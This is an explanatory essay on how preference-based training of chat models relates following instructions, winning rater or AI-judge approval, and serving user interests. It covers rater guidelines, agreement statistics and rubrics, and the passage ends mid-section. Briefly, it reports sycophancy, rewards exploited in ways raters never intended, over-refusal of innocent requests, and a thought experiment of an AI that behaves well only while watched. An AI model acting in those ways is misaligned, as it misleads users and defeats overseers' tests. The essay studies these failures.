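# Why preference-based training makes instruction, approval and user interest coincide on common requests

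## Three targets for a good answer, and how a chat model is trained

A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model that answers requests in conversation. Developers first train a neural network to predict text, then train it further on example answers and on judgments of which of two answers is better. Training on these judgments is called preference-based training. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

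People variously describe the aim of training a chat model as getting it to follow instructions, give answers that people prefer, or help its users. On most everyday requests, the same answer meets all three aims, but on some, the best answer depends on the aim.

### Three targets and one request

The *instruction target* is to do what the request says, including any constraints it states. The *approval target* is to produce the answer that the judge will rate highest. The judge may be a rater (a person paid to compare answers, usually not the user) or an AI judge (a language model that does the same job). The *interest target* is to produce the answer that leaves the user better off, in the user's own later, informed judgment.

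Suppose a user pastes in the transcript of a short meeting and asks for a three-sentence summary for a manager. In the meeting the team postponed a product launch by two weeks because a supplier was late, asked one member to find a second supplier, and discussed a larger budget without deciding anything. Four answers are on offer:

- Answer A gives the delay, the supplier task and the open budget question in three sentences.
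- Answer B gives the same facts in eleven sentences.
- Answer C is three smooth sentences, the last of which reports that the team approved the larger budget.
- Answer D offers tips for running better meetings.

Suppose also that the user attended the meeting and will read the summary before sending it, and that the rater has read the whole transcript. Then all three targets give the order A, B, C, D. A does everything the request asks. B is too long, but it takes the user only a minute to cut. C keeps to the limit but misreports the meeting, which is a worse fault in a summary, and the user has to catch and fix the error. D is useless. This order treats accuracy as part of the task, because a text that reports a decision nobody made doesn't really summarize the meeting. Someone who reads instructions very literally might put C above B.

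If the transcript were instead sixty pages long and the rater only skimmed it, C would look like the more useful summary because it ends with a firm decision, while A ends with an open question. The rater would therefore rank C first.

| Answer | Instruction | Interest | Approval, transcript read | Approval, transcript skimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate, three sentences | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
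| B: accurate, eleven sentences | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C: three sentences, invented decision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D: off topic | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A and C now form a *conflict pair*, meaning two answers to the same request that at least two of the targets rank in opposite order. B and C form another. The targets' original agreement could also have failed on C and D. If the user had missed the meeting and forwarded C unchecked, the manager might have planned around money that nobody had approved. C would then have served the user worse than D, which is obviously useless.

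### How the targets relate to Gabriel's list

The philosopher Iason Gabriel drew finer distinctions before chat models were common. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six things an AI system might align with:

1. Instructions: what I tell it to do.
2. Expressed intentions: what I mean by telling it.
3. Revealed preferences: what my behavior shows I prefer.
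4. Informed preferences: what I would want if I were rational and informed.
5. Interest or well-being: what is best for me, objectively speaking.
6. Values: what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it.

Each entry fixes a fault in the one before it. A system that follows instructions may take them too literally, as when King Midas got his wish and everything he touched turned to gold. Following intentions avoids that, but a person can intend something foolish or cruel. Behavior is no safer a guide, since people choose things that harm them and, after long hardship, learn to want less than they could have. Correcting for ignorance and bad reasoning removes many of these errors, though Gabriel follows Hume in holding that a fully informed person who reasons well about means can still have self-destructive ends. An objective standard of well-being deals with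 self-harm, but it leaves out what people owe to others. For example, stealing may be in my interest even though I have no right to do it. Gabriel therefore favors principles that give users some room to direct the system but limit what it may do.

The instruction target matches Gabriel's "instructions", including stated constraints. The interest target combines two of Gabriel's entries. It concerns the user's well-being, but measures it by the user's informed judgment, whereas Gabriel's fifth entry uses an objective standard. The approval target has no matching entry. Revealed preferences come closest, but the choices usually reveal a rater's preferences rather than the user's. None of the three targets covers values, since a letter that cleverly cheats its recipient could follow the instruction, please an inattentive rater and benefit the user.

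A user's expressed intentions fall between the targets, and in practice they enter training through the rater's judgment. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes its goal as aligning the model with the user's inferred intention. Hired labelers inferred this intention from the text of the request alone, and the paper acknowledges that their reading could differ from what the user meant.

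According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), the AI literature often confuses the items on Gabriel's list, and a reward function, the rule that scores a system's behavior during training, could encode any of them with minor modifications. If that is right, the mathematics of training does not determine the target, which depends mostly on whose judgment developers collect and about what.

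### Who decides what is in a user's interest?

This is the weak point of the interest target, and every available answer has a cost.

One could appeal to an objective account of well-being. Gabriel thinks disagreement about well-being is fairly narrow, since most people accept that it includes health, security, education, autonomy and relationships. But someone has to apply such a list to a particular user, and with a chat model that is likely to be the company that trains it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks but does not settle who has the standing to define flourishing (individuals, communities, AI companies, democratic institutions), and when resisting a user's stated preference would infringe that user's liberty.

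Deferring to whatever the user asks for would instead avoid paternalism, but it runs into the problems with preferences again. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (adjusted to fit poor circumstances). *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models toward long-run well-being, concedes that heavy-handed guidance can provoke resistance, but denies that choices guided solely by self-interest reliably make people better off.

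A middle course is to treat the chat model as a fiduciary, the legal term for someone, such as a trustee, who must act in another person's best interests. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) defends this approach and accepts that a fiduciary agent would sometimes depart from what the user says they want. The paper answers the worry about autonomy by arguing that a fiduciary advises and does not act as a moral authority. That seems a reasonable account of the role, but it leaves out how the adviser learns the client's interests.

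The main attraction of using the user's own informed and later judgment is that the user decides whether an answer was good. But that judgment is often hypothetical, because users rarely learn everything relevant to an answer they received. "Later" is also vague. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) asks how to weigh present against long-term well-being, and suggests that instant help with a task may satisfy a person's need for competence only shallowly. Someone who gets a good meeting summary every week may be glad of it each time but regret, years later, never having learned to write one. The answers may also shape the judgment. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, note that human preferences drift constantly with experience, which leaves no obvious time to measure them.

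This difficulty matters little for the meeting summary, because A is better than C on any plausible account of the user's interest. It matters more when someone asks for advice about a job, a marriage or a political question, where two sensible people could disagree about whether the same answer helped.

### From text predictor to chat model

The classic recipe, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, has a handful of stages. Each produces something that the next one needs.

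**Pretraining** on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. A base model given the meeting transcript might well write more of the meeting.

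**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the base model to imitate *demonstrations*, which are example answers to requests. Answer A could serve as a demonstration. The model still learns to predict the next piece of text, but of the request and the answer, only predictions of the answer count in training. After SFT, the model responds in the form of an answer. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors supplied demonstrations for roughly 13,000 requests.

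The next stage produces **preference labels**, which are records of which answer a judge preferred among several to the same request. Most of the answers are sampled from the SFT model. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers per request, for about 33,000 requests. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so "what the rater approves" combines the judgments of people who sometimes disagree.

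In the **reward model** stage, developers use those labels to train a model that gives any answer to any request a numerical score. They usually start with a language model and replace the part that produces words with one that produces a single number. If the labels consistently favor accurate summaries, the model should score accurate summaries higher, including ones no rater has seen.

**RLHF**, in the narrow sense of the final stage, uses the SFT model, the reward model and a new set of requests. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person judges these answers; InstructGPT's 31,000 requests for this stage had no human labels. The training also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's word choices drift from those of the SFT model. Because the score only approximates human judgment, a model trained to maximize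 the score without this penalty tends to produce answers that score well for reasons the raters never had in mind. With the penalty, the resulting chat model scores better than the SFT model but still resembles it.

Training recipes have grown since then. Tülu 3, which Lambert describes as a fully open example from 2024, used about a million demonstrations, most of them machine-written, and about a million preference pairs. It then added reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. As of 2026, leading models go through many rounds of training, and some developers train several specialist models and distill them into one. Preference training is still one component. It is much harder to write a program that checks whether a meeting summary will serve the user than one that counts its sentences.

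Users have only a small part in the classic training recipe. They may write the requests, but nobody records whether the answers left them better off. Instructions matter because the people who write demonstrations and rank answers pay attention to them. The labels directly measure approval. Lambert and colleagues accordingly describe a reward model as a target for optimization, not an accurate representation of human values.

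### What it means for the targets to coincide

The targets *coincide* on a request when they rank the answers that somebody actually compared in the same order. With a careful rater, every target gives the same ranking for all six pairs of A, B, C and D. The targets might still have disagreed about a fifth answer that nobody sampled, and we couldn't tell that from their agreement on the other four.

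InstructGPT offers some evidence that such agreement is common. After training on approval, the model followed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3, the base model it started from. On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, it made up information in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. Labelers made these assessments too, so the figures are not fully independent of approval. Still, they suggest that the answers labelers preferred were often ones that followed the request and kept to the facts.

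That agreement makes it hard to tell what a model has learned. Suppose three models each perfectly pursue a different one of the three targets. Given the short transcript and the careful rater, all three produce A, and they will keep matching over a thousand similar requests. Gabriel describes a similar problem in inferring what people want from what they do. Many different reward functions make the same behavior optimal, which Ng and Russell called "degeneracy".

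More recent work states the problem for AI systems in general. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025) illustrates it with an imaginary AI gardener that keeps varied beds while people are watching and replaces them with low-maintenance grass once the people leave. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states formally that if a model can respond to signals that correlate with being tested, its behavior on a finite set of tests cannot, in general, distinguish an aligned model from one that is aligned only when tested.

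The three imagined models write the same meeting summary only because it meets all three targets, and none of them is hiding anything. A real model may not pursue any of the targets in a unified way. It may simply have picked up a habit of writing short, accurate summaries from the demonstrations it was trained on.

Knowing how a model was trained doesn't settle which of the three targets it will follow when they conflict. The reward model's score tracks approval, but if approval, instruction and interest agree on every pair, rewarding one equally rewards the other two. Conflict pairs can supply evidence of which one the model follows. With the sixty-page transcript and a rater known to skim, a model that pursues approval would produce C, while a model that pursues instruction or interest would still produce A. Distinguishing instruction from interest takes a different request, one whose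 wording asks for something that would leave the user worse off.

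## What writers, raters and AI judges are told to reward

Developers give the people who prepare a chat model's training data rules for what a good demonstration looks like and how to choose between two answers. Under many of these rules, a conscientious rater approves of answers that also follow the user's instructions or serve the user's interests. Instruction, approval and user interest therefore coincide partly because of the rules developers write.

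### Demonstrations

In the meeting transcript example, someone writing a demonstration reads the request, works out what the user wants and produces something like Answer A. The writer uses three sentences because the user asked for three, makes the summary accurate because a wrong one wouldn't help the user, and makes it read well because a reviewer may look at it.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps none of these reasons. For a request x and a demonstration y, which consists of word pieces y₁ to y_T, training lowers this quantity:

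loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

Here p is the probability the model gives to each next piece of text. The formula contains only the request and the text. If one writer cares only about obeying, another only about pleasing a reviewer, and a third only about the user, but all three write A, their demonstrations train the model in exactly the same way.

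A demonstration also comes without a rejected answer. When a rater prefers one answer to another that differs mainly in length, the choice suggests that length mattered, and a preference over a less accurate answer suggests that accuracy did. A single demonstration doesn't show which of its virtues the writer would have given up first. Thousands of them reveal somewhat more. If the answers have three sentences only when the requests ask for three, the model can learn to respect length limits. But this works only for features that vary from request to request. If writers try to obey, please and help every time, their demonstrations don't show which of these aims they would put first when the aims conflict.

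For InstructGPT, labelers wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training requests at this stage, and users of OpenAI's programming interface supplied the other 1,430. OpenAI needed the labelers' requests to get started because people seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. Some labelers made up any task they liked. Others wrote an instruction with several worked examples, or imitated uses that customers had described when they applied for access. OpenAI also built several training items from one instruction by varying the examples, so there were fewer than 11,295 separate ideas.

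When the same workforce writes the requests and the answers, the literal meaning of a request rarely differs from what its writer intended. The writer knows what the request means, and a colleague with the same briefing will probably read it the same way. I suspect that people also tend to write requests they know how to answer, like anyone setting an exercise.

 

More importantly, nobody was waiting for the answer. For almost nine in ten demonstrations the user was imaginary, and so was the user's interest.

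Approval also influenced the imitation stage, because OpenAI picked the final SFT model by its reward-model score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting unseen demonstrations after the first of 16 passes through the data, but that further passes raised both their reward-model scores and their ratings from people.

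### OpenAI's rules for comparing answers

OpenAI revised its labeling instructions several times during the InstructGPT project. The fullest published excerpt comes from the final evaluations, when labelers were scoring finished models, so the wording during training may have differed.

The most general rule was to infer what the user intended. Labelers were to favor an answer to the question the user meant to ask, even if the user had asked it badly, and to remember that "football" doesn't mean American football to most of the world. This ties approval to the user's interest. Labelers have to guess what the user needs and should reward that even when it differs from the literal request.

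OpenAI limited the guessing by having labelers skip requests where the task was very unclear. This ties approval to instruction, because a rater can reward a response for following an instruction only after working out what the instruction means. Skipping also removes some of the requests on which instruction, approval and user interest most easily diverge. Some ambiguous requests remained, and labelers marked 7.9% of the reward model's training requests as ambiguous.

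Rewarding truthfulness has different effects on different tasks. In a summary, labelers were to penalize details that the source didn't contain. This makes accuracy part of the task, so following the instruction also serves the user's interest, which is why Answer C loses to Answer A. But if a question rests on a false premise, such as why some politician went to jail when she never did, the labeler should reward an answer that rejects the premise. Approval then matches the user's interest, but the answer follows the instruction a little less closely, since the user asked for an explanation and gets a correction.

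The rule against harm also ties approval to the user's interest where it covers bad advice to the user. But much of the rule concerns harm to others, including insults to social groups, damage to property and harm to the environment, which falls outside instruction, approval and user interest.

These rules can conflict, so OpenAI told labelers how to trade them off. In the final evaluations, truthfulness and harmlessness usually outranked helpfulness. A labeler could rank a less truthful or harmless answer first only if it was much more helpful, the difference in truthfulness or harmlessness was slight, and the task didn't involve a high-stakes matter such as a loan, therapy, or medical or legal advice. If two answers were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, the labeler was to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the end user, or record a tie if neither was clearly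 more likely to.

For borderline cases, labelers were told to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant trying to help them with the task. This ties approval to the user's interest by putting the labeler in the user's place. It works well when the labeler and the user are alike. A labeler can easily imagine wanting a correct meeting summary, but one who has never programmed is less able to judge which of two explanations of a bug a programmer would prefer.

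### Approval depends on the instructions

During training, OpenAI reversed the order of priority and had labelers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI explained that it cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that training for them would have required difficult decisions about refusals. Applications carry different levels of risk, and a model that learned to refuse might start refusing innocent requests too.

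Suppose a user asks for a meeting summary that says the team approved the larger budget. One answer complies, and another says the team discussed the budget without deciding. A labeler following the training priority might well choose the first answer, while the same labeler following the evaluation priority should choose the second. Only the priority differs, so the approval target depends on the instructions raters follow as well as on what they like.

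*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) supports this in a much simpler setting. People compared short drives through a grid, in which the vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. The drive with more points so far may not be the one with better decisions, so people can reasonably disagree about which is preferable. The researchers kept the scoring fixed and tried to change how people applied it. Training people to use a particular standard brought their choices close to that standard. Changing only the wording of the question also affected their choices, but only for some standards and settings. When people had to apply their training to a new kind of task, they no longer followed any one standard, possibly because the exercise had tired them.

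These results come from driving games, which are very different from advice or summaries, so we can't tell from them how large the effect is for chat models. Still, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues sensibly conclude from this and related work that we should treat preference labels as survey answers, which depend on the questions asked.

Early in the project, OpenAI's labelers marked whether each output was "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped the label because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text. Many of the requests came from customers trying things out in a web interface, so the labelers couldn't see any eventual use. OpenAI replaced the label with more specific questions, including whether an answer would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, whether it contained sexual or violent content, and whether it denigrated a protected group. Labelers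 could still mark harmful advice, which is sometimes recognizable from the text alone.

That was a reasonable decision, and it shows a limit of the rules. Even when OpenAI told raters to care about the user's interest, it couldn't give them the facts that interest depended on.

### Selecting raters and measuring agreement

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's labelers with a screening test that selected people whose judgments already somewhat matched its researchers'. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and OpenAI compared their answers with the researchers'. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate requests, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement and a grade of 6, then made the final choice subjectively.

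The screening test doesn't seem to explain why labelers agreed with one another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that labelers who hadn't taken the test and had produced no training data agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. In an earlier summarization project, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

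Two people flipping coins would agree on half of all pairs, so 73% agreement is a little under halfway from chance to unanimity. The figure also doesn't show why raters agree, since two raters who both skimmed the sixty-page transcript would both choose C as the best summary.

Later datasets report much higher agreement, partly because their makers removed samples on which raters disagreed. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 is a public collection of about 10,700 requests with two rated answers each. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) measures agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The weighting counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. For helpfulness, kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after NVIDIA and its vendor clarified the guidelines and dropped unreliable annotators, and to 0.791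 after they removed the remaining samples with large disagreements. In total, they excluded about half of all annotations.

Among other things, they clarified how to judge helpfulness when a request is unclear. Raters would differ on such requests if some went by the words and others by the user's needs. A rule for these cases raises agreement by settling in advance which to go by.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, by collecting three to five judgments per pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They kept the three judgments closest to one another and discarded the pair if even these differed by more than two points. The dataset has over 40,000 comparisons and a kappa of 0.89.

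This filter can hide the disagreement in a conflict pair. If three of five raters favor the answer that obeys the request and score the pair −2, while the other two favor the answer that would serve the user better and score it +2, the filter keeps the three matching scores and records a unanimous win for obedience. If there are only three raters and they split two to one, it discards the pair. Wang and colleagues had a good reason for the filter, because large disagreements often mean that someone was careless. But the filter can't distinguish a careless rater from one who took the other side of a real conflict.

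### Who writes the request and who judges the answer

An early project at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, took nearly the opposite approach to OpenAI's detailed rules. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" means. Workers chatted with a model about any text-based task. At each turn, they chose the more helpful and honest of two replies and continued the conversation from there.

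The person who judged the answer had therefore also written the request, so they didn't have to guess what it meant. They also had a small stake in the answer, because a useless reply would make the next turn harder. Their approval is closer to the user's interest than approval in InstructGPT's comparisons, at least if we treat a paid crowdworker as a user.

The researchers selected workers by how well and how variedly they wrote, guessing that good writers would be good judges. They didn't filter workers by agreement, and later found that their own choices matched the workers' only about 63% of the time, which they called poor. They told workers that "lying isn't helpful", which tied approval to honesty. But they didn't expect much fact-checking, which weakened that connection, and workers often preferred replies that contained dead web links.

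NVIDIA used different people to write the requests and judge the answers. Over 95% of the requests in HelpSteer2 came from ChatGPT conversations that users had voluntarily shared, and paid annotators judged new answers to those requests. HelpSteer3-Preference also reused real conversations, but assigned questions on science and code to annotators with relevant degrees or work experience. Annotators could search the web to check facts, but they could not ask a chatbot.

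NVIDIA also told these annotators to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, such as which stock to buy. It limited the earlier conversation to 2,000 words, so a sixty-page transcript would never have reached a rater. These exclusions make the remaining labels more reliable, but they also remove many of the cases where an answer can please a rater and still hurt the user.

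| Data | Who wrote the requests | Who judged the answers | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT comparisons | Mostly users, about a fifth labelers | Screened contractors | 73% between labelers |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers | The same crowdworker | 63% with researchers |
| HelpSteer2 | Mostly ChatGPT users | Paid annotators | Kappa 0.79 after filtering |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | ChatGPT users | Paid annotators, some of them specialists | Kappa 0.89 after filtering |

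The agreement figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the datasets by quality. There is even less to compare for most commercial models, because developers usually say little about their preference data, as Wang and colleagues complain. Their example is Llama 2, for which Meta disclosed using over a million comparisons.

People who judge answers to their own requests may be more likely to reward sycophancy, the tendency to side with a user's mistaken view. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, ask why raters would favor sycophantic answers. A rater might find them kinder, or might share the mistake and prefer the answer that matches their own belief, which the paper calls self-agreement. If self-agreement matters much, the bias should be greatest when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues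 call this arrangement author-coupled labeling, and conjecture that it produces more sycophantic reward models and chat models than independent labeling does.

Suppose that one person in five believes a certain false claim, and that raters choose the answer matching their own belief nine times in ten. The people who assert the claim in their requests are the ones who believe it, so if they also judge the answers, they prefer agreement 90% of the time. Only one in five independent raters believes the claim, so they prefer agreement 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of the time, and their labels favor correction overall. The paper measures this bias as the log-odds of preferring agreement to correction, which falls from about +2.2 to about −1.0 when independent raters replace the requesters.

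Independent labeling helps much more against unusual mistakes than against popular ones. By the same arithmetic, if four people in five believed the claim, independent raters would still prefer the agreeing answer 74% of the time.

There are other reasons for doubt. Crowdworkers who make up requests for pay may not be stating their own beliefs. A rater who favors agreement out of kindness can do so on a stranger's behalf, so separating the roles wouldn't prevent that, and raters would again have to guess what the writer meant. The paper's experiments don't resolve this, because they score prepared answers with existing reward models and never compare the two ways of collecting labels. Comparing Anthropic's data with NVIDIA's wouldn't resolve it either, since the workers, models and instructions all differ. A proper test would have both the writers and other people judge the same answers to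 the same sincere requests.

The conjecture would also apply outside paid labeling, because an ordinary user who gives an answer a thumbs-up is judging a response to their own request.

### AI judges

An AI judge is cheaper than a rater and doesn't get tired. It could read all sixty pages of the transcript, notice that nobody approved the budget, and rank A above C again. Developers of public datasets adopted AI judges early. UltraFeedback and Nectar, both from 2023, used GPT-4 in place of human annotators.

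How well do these judges match people? *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* offers one check.

In a 2025 paper, GPT-4o judged whether each of 300 answers suggested that the person asking had done something wrong. The paper's five authors did the same task, with three independently labeling each answer. GPT-4o matched the majority label 81.5% of the time, while the authors matched one another 75.2% of the time.

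GPT-4o did about as well as one more annotator would, assuming that each person gives the right yes-or-no label about 85% of the time and that their errors are independent. Two such people would agree about 75% of the time, and an equally accurate fourth person would agree with the majority of the other three about 81% of the time. The second figure is higher because a majority is more reliable than any single member, so GPT-4o's agreement with the majority doesn't show that it judged better than the people did.

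*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) finds something similar in a smaller check. Four annotators sorted answers to mathematical and medical questions into three classes. On the 38 complete answers, their average kappa with one another was 0.63, and the AI judge's kappa with their majority was 0.70. The judge mostly erred by marking answers wrong that people had marked right. Errors in one direction don't cancel out across a dataset the way annotators' random errors partly do.

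Both checks concern fairly narrow classifications, so neither shows that an AI judge can identify which of two pieces of career advice will serve a stranger better. The people who set the standard might not have known which was better either.

AI judges also respond to things that shouldn't matter. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews experiments in which judges gave more weight to the stated author of a text than to the text itself. In one, the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them. Developers can hide the names more easily than the style, and Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to write like it.

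An AI judge didn't write the user's request, so it is independent in the sense that matters for the author-coupling conjecture. But if it was trained on much the same text as the model it judges, the two may share misconceptions. The judge will then approve of errors it would make itself, which resembles self-agreement in human raters.

Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, even though these companies had the strongest models to use as judges.

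### Written specifications and rubrics

Developers now also write long descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Under both, models should do more than obey instructions literally, and they should avoid flattery. Such a document becomes a source of labels when a rater or an AI judge scores answers against it.

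Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, since explicit rules or oversight by models could avoid passing on the biases of human annotators. This seems right but incomplete. A judge has less room to reward agreement for feeling kind when a rule requires correcting false premises, but someone still has to interpret the rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which annotators had wide discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and honesty, and often interpreted them differently. Whoever applies a principle of respecting the user's wishes and caring about their well-being still has to decide the hard cases.

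A rubric narrows that discretion by listing criteria for a particular request. For the meeting summary, the criteria might be that the answer has three sentences, mentions the supplier and reports only decisions the team made. The main attraction, as described in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), is that splitting quality into explicit criteria makes the supervision easier to interpret. Researchers now use rubrics in training on tasks where no program can check the answer.

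*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the method as a generalization of training with automatic checks. Each criterion gets a score c and a weight w, and the reward combines them. Leaving aside any rescaling, a weighted sum of k criteria looks like this:

reward = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_kc_k

A rubric with a single criterion, a weight of 1 and a program that compares the answer with a known solution gives the usual reward for mathematics problems. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), one group got better results by combining automatic checks on closed problems with rubrics on open questions than by using either alone. Another group used material from the web to write rubrics for individual questions.

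### Does separate scoring keep the targets apart?

If raters record only which answer is better, a reward model may mistake length for quality, because longer answers are often more helpful. HelpSteer2's annotators instead gave separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the reward model learned to predict all five. Wang and colleagues argue that a model that has to predict verbosity separately can distinguish it from overall quality.

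The separate scores don't correspond to the three targets, however. In the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, a single rating for correctness and completeness covers both factual accuracy and doing what the request asked. Annotators had separate checkboxes for "incorrect information" and missed requirements, but both faults lowered the same rating. An answer that followed the instructions but made a false claim could therefore get the same score as an accurate one that ignored a constraint. In HelpSteer2, correctness and overall helpfulness were very strongly correlated.

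Splitting a judgment into parts doesn't always make it more objective. HelpSteer2's annotators agreed much more on helpfulness (final kappa 0.79) than on coherence or complexity (about 0.43 each). Agreement on coherence may be low only because nearly all the answers were coherent, which left few differences for annotators to agree on.

Even well-chosen criteria produce scores that must be processed before they can train a model. Suppose a judge marks the meeting summaries on whether they keep to three sentences, make no unsupported claims and give the manager a definite conclusion. A sensible person might include the last criterion because a definite conclusion usually improves a summary.

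| Answer | Three sentences | No unsupported claims | Definite conclusion | Sum with equal weights | Sum with accuracy doubled | Sum with conclusion doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

You can see from the separate marks, but not from the sums, that A and C have different strengths. They tie with equal weights, A wins if accuracy counts double, and C wins if the conclusion does. A model trained on the sum receives only one number for each answer. Whoever chose the weights has already decided how much each strength counts, perhaps without noticing the conflict between them.

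A developer can improve on a plain sum by giving no reward to an answer with an unsupported claim, which puts C last whatever its other merits. OpenAI's evaluation rules similarly let helpfulness outweigh truthfulness only under stated conditions. Another option is to avoid a single total. NVIDIA's SteerLM method lets developers specify the level of each attribute they want in an answer, though they still have to choose those levels.

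Separate scoring is most useful for distinguishing instruction from approval, since a program can count an answer's sentences whether or not a rater liked it. It is less useful for distinguishing approval from user interest. A rubric can include a line for whether the answer will serve the user well, but a rater or an AI judge has to score it, usually knowing nothing about the user beyond the conversation.

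## Why ordinary requests and sampled answers keep the targets in agreement

Raters follow rules for choosing between answers, but how hard the choice is depends on the request and the answers being compared. On most everyday requests, the same qualities make an answer obedient, pleasing and useful. And when one answer is much more competent than the other, raters usually prefer it whichever standard they apply.

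### What people ask for

OpenAI's contractors sorted the customer requests used to train InstructGPT's reward model by type. Nearly half (45.6%) asked for new text, such as a short story about a bear that befriends a seal at the beach. Open questions made up 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2%, chat 8.4%, rewriting 6.6% and summarization 4.2%. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the requests came from the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. The mix reflects people experimenting with a developer tool before ChatGPT existed.

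Much larger samples are now available. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, had a language model classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. No person read the messages. OpenAI has since applied the same classification instructions to a million messages a month, in a data series called Signals. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) report these shares from the October 2026 release:

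| Topic | What it includes | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | How-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | Editing, drafting, translation, summaries, fiction | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | Facts, products, recipes | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Images and other media | Creating or analyzing images | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical help | Programming, mathematics, data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |

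The remaining messages include small talk, role play, personal reflection and requests the classifier couldn't categorize. By subtraction, their share grew from about 8% to about 17%. Work-related messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of the total.

These shares are approximate. Chatterji and colleagues put information seeking at 24% in mid-2025, while Signals puts it at 18.3% in June 2025, and Search Engine Journal found no explanation in OpenAI's release for the gap. The data also exclude business accounts, minors, users who opted out of training, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Chatterji and colleagues suspect that the share of technical help shrank partly because programmers moved to tools outside ChatGPT.

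Global averages also hide local uses. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same title, analyzed 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Most were personal, and they included questions about religion, health and earning money online. Conversations combining a personal disclosure with a concrete request grew to a fifth or more of use. Work requests are becoming more varied too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) sorts them into 165 activities. According to Search Engine Journal, the ten most common made up 51.1% of a typical country's classified work messages in the third quarter of 2026, down from 56.0% in early 2025.

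Developers adjust this mix before training on it. OpenAI capped InstructGPT's data at 200 requests per user. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA grouped shared ChatGPT requests into about 1,000 topics, drew evenly from each, and gave the most complex requests double weight. They wanted variety, but their sampling also gives popular, easy kinds of request a smaller share of the labels than they have in daily use.

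### Why an ordinary request is easy to judge

In about two-thirds of the writing messages that Chatterji and colleagues classified, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied. For example, a user might paste in a paragraph from an internal report and ask for a more formal version. Four features of this request help keep the targets in agreement.

The user can immediately compare the revised text with the original and notice if a sentence is missing. A rater can do the same, so an answer that only looks good is unlikely to win approval.

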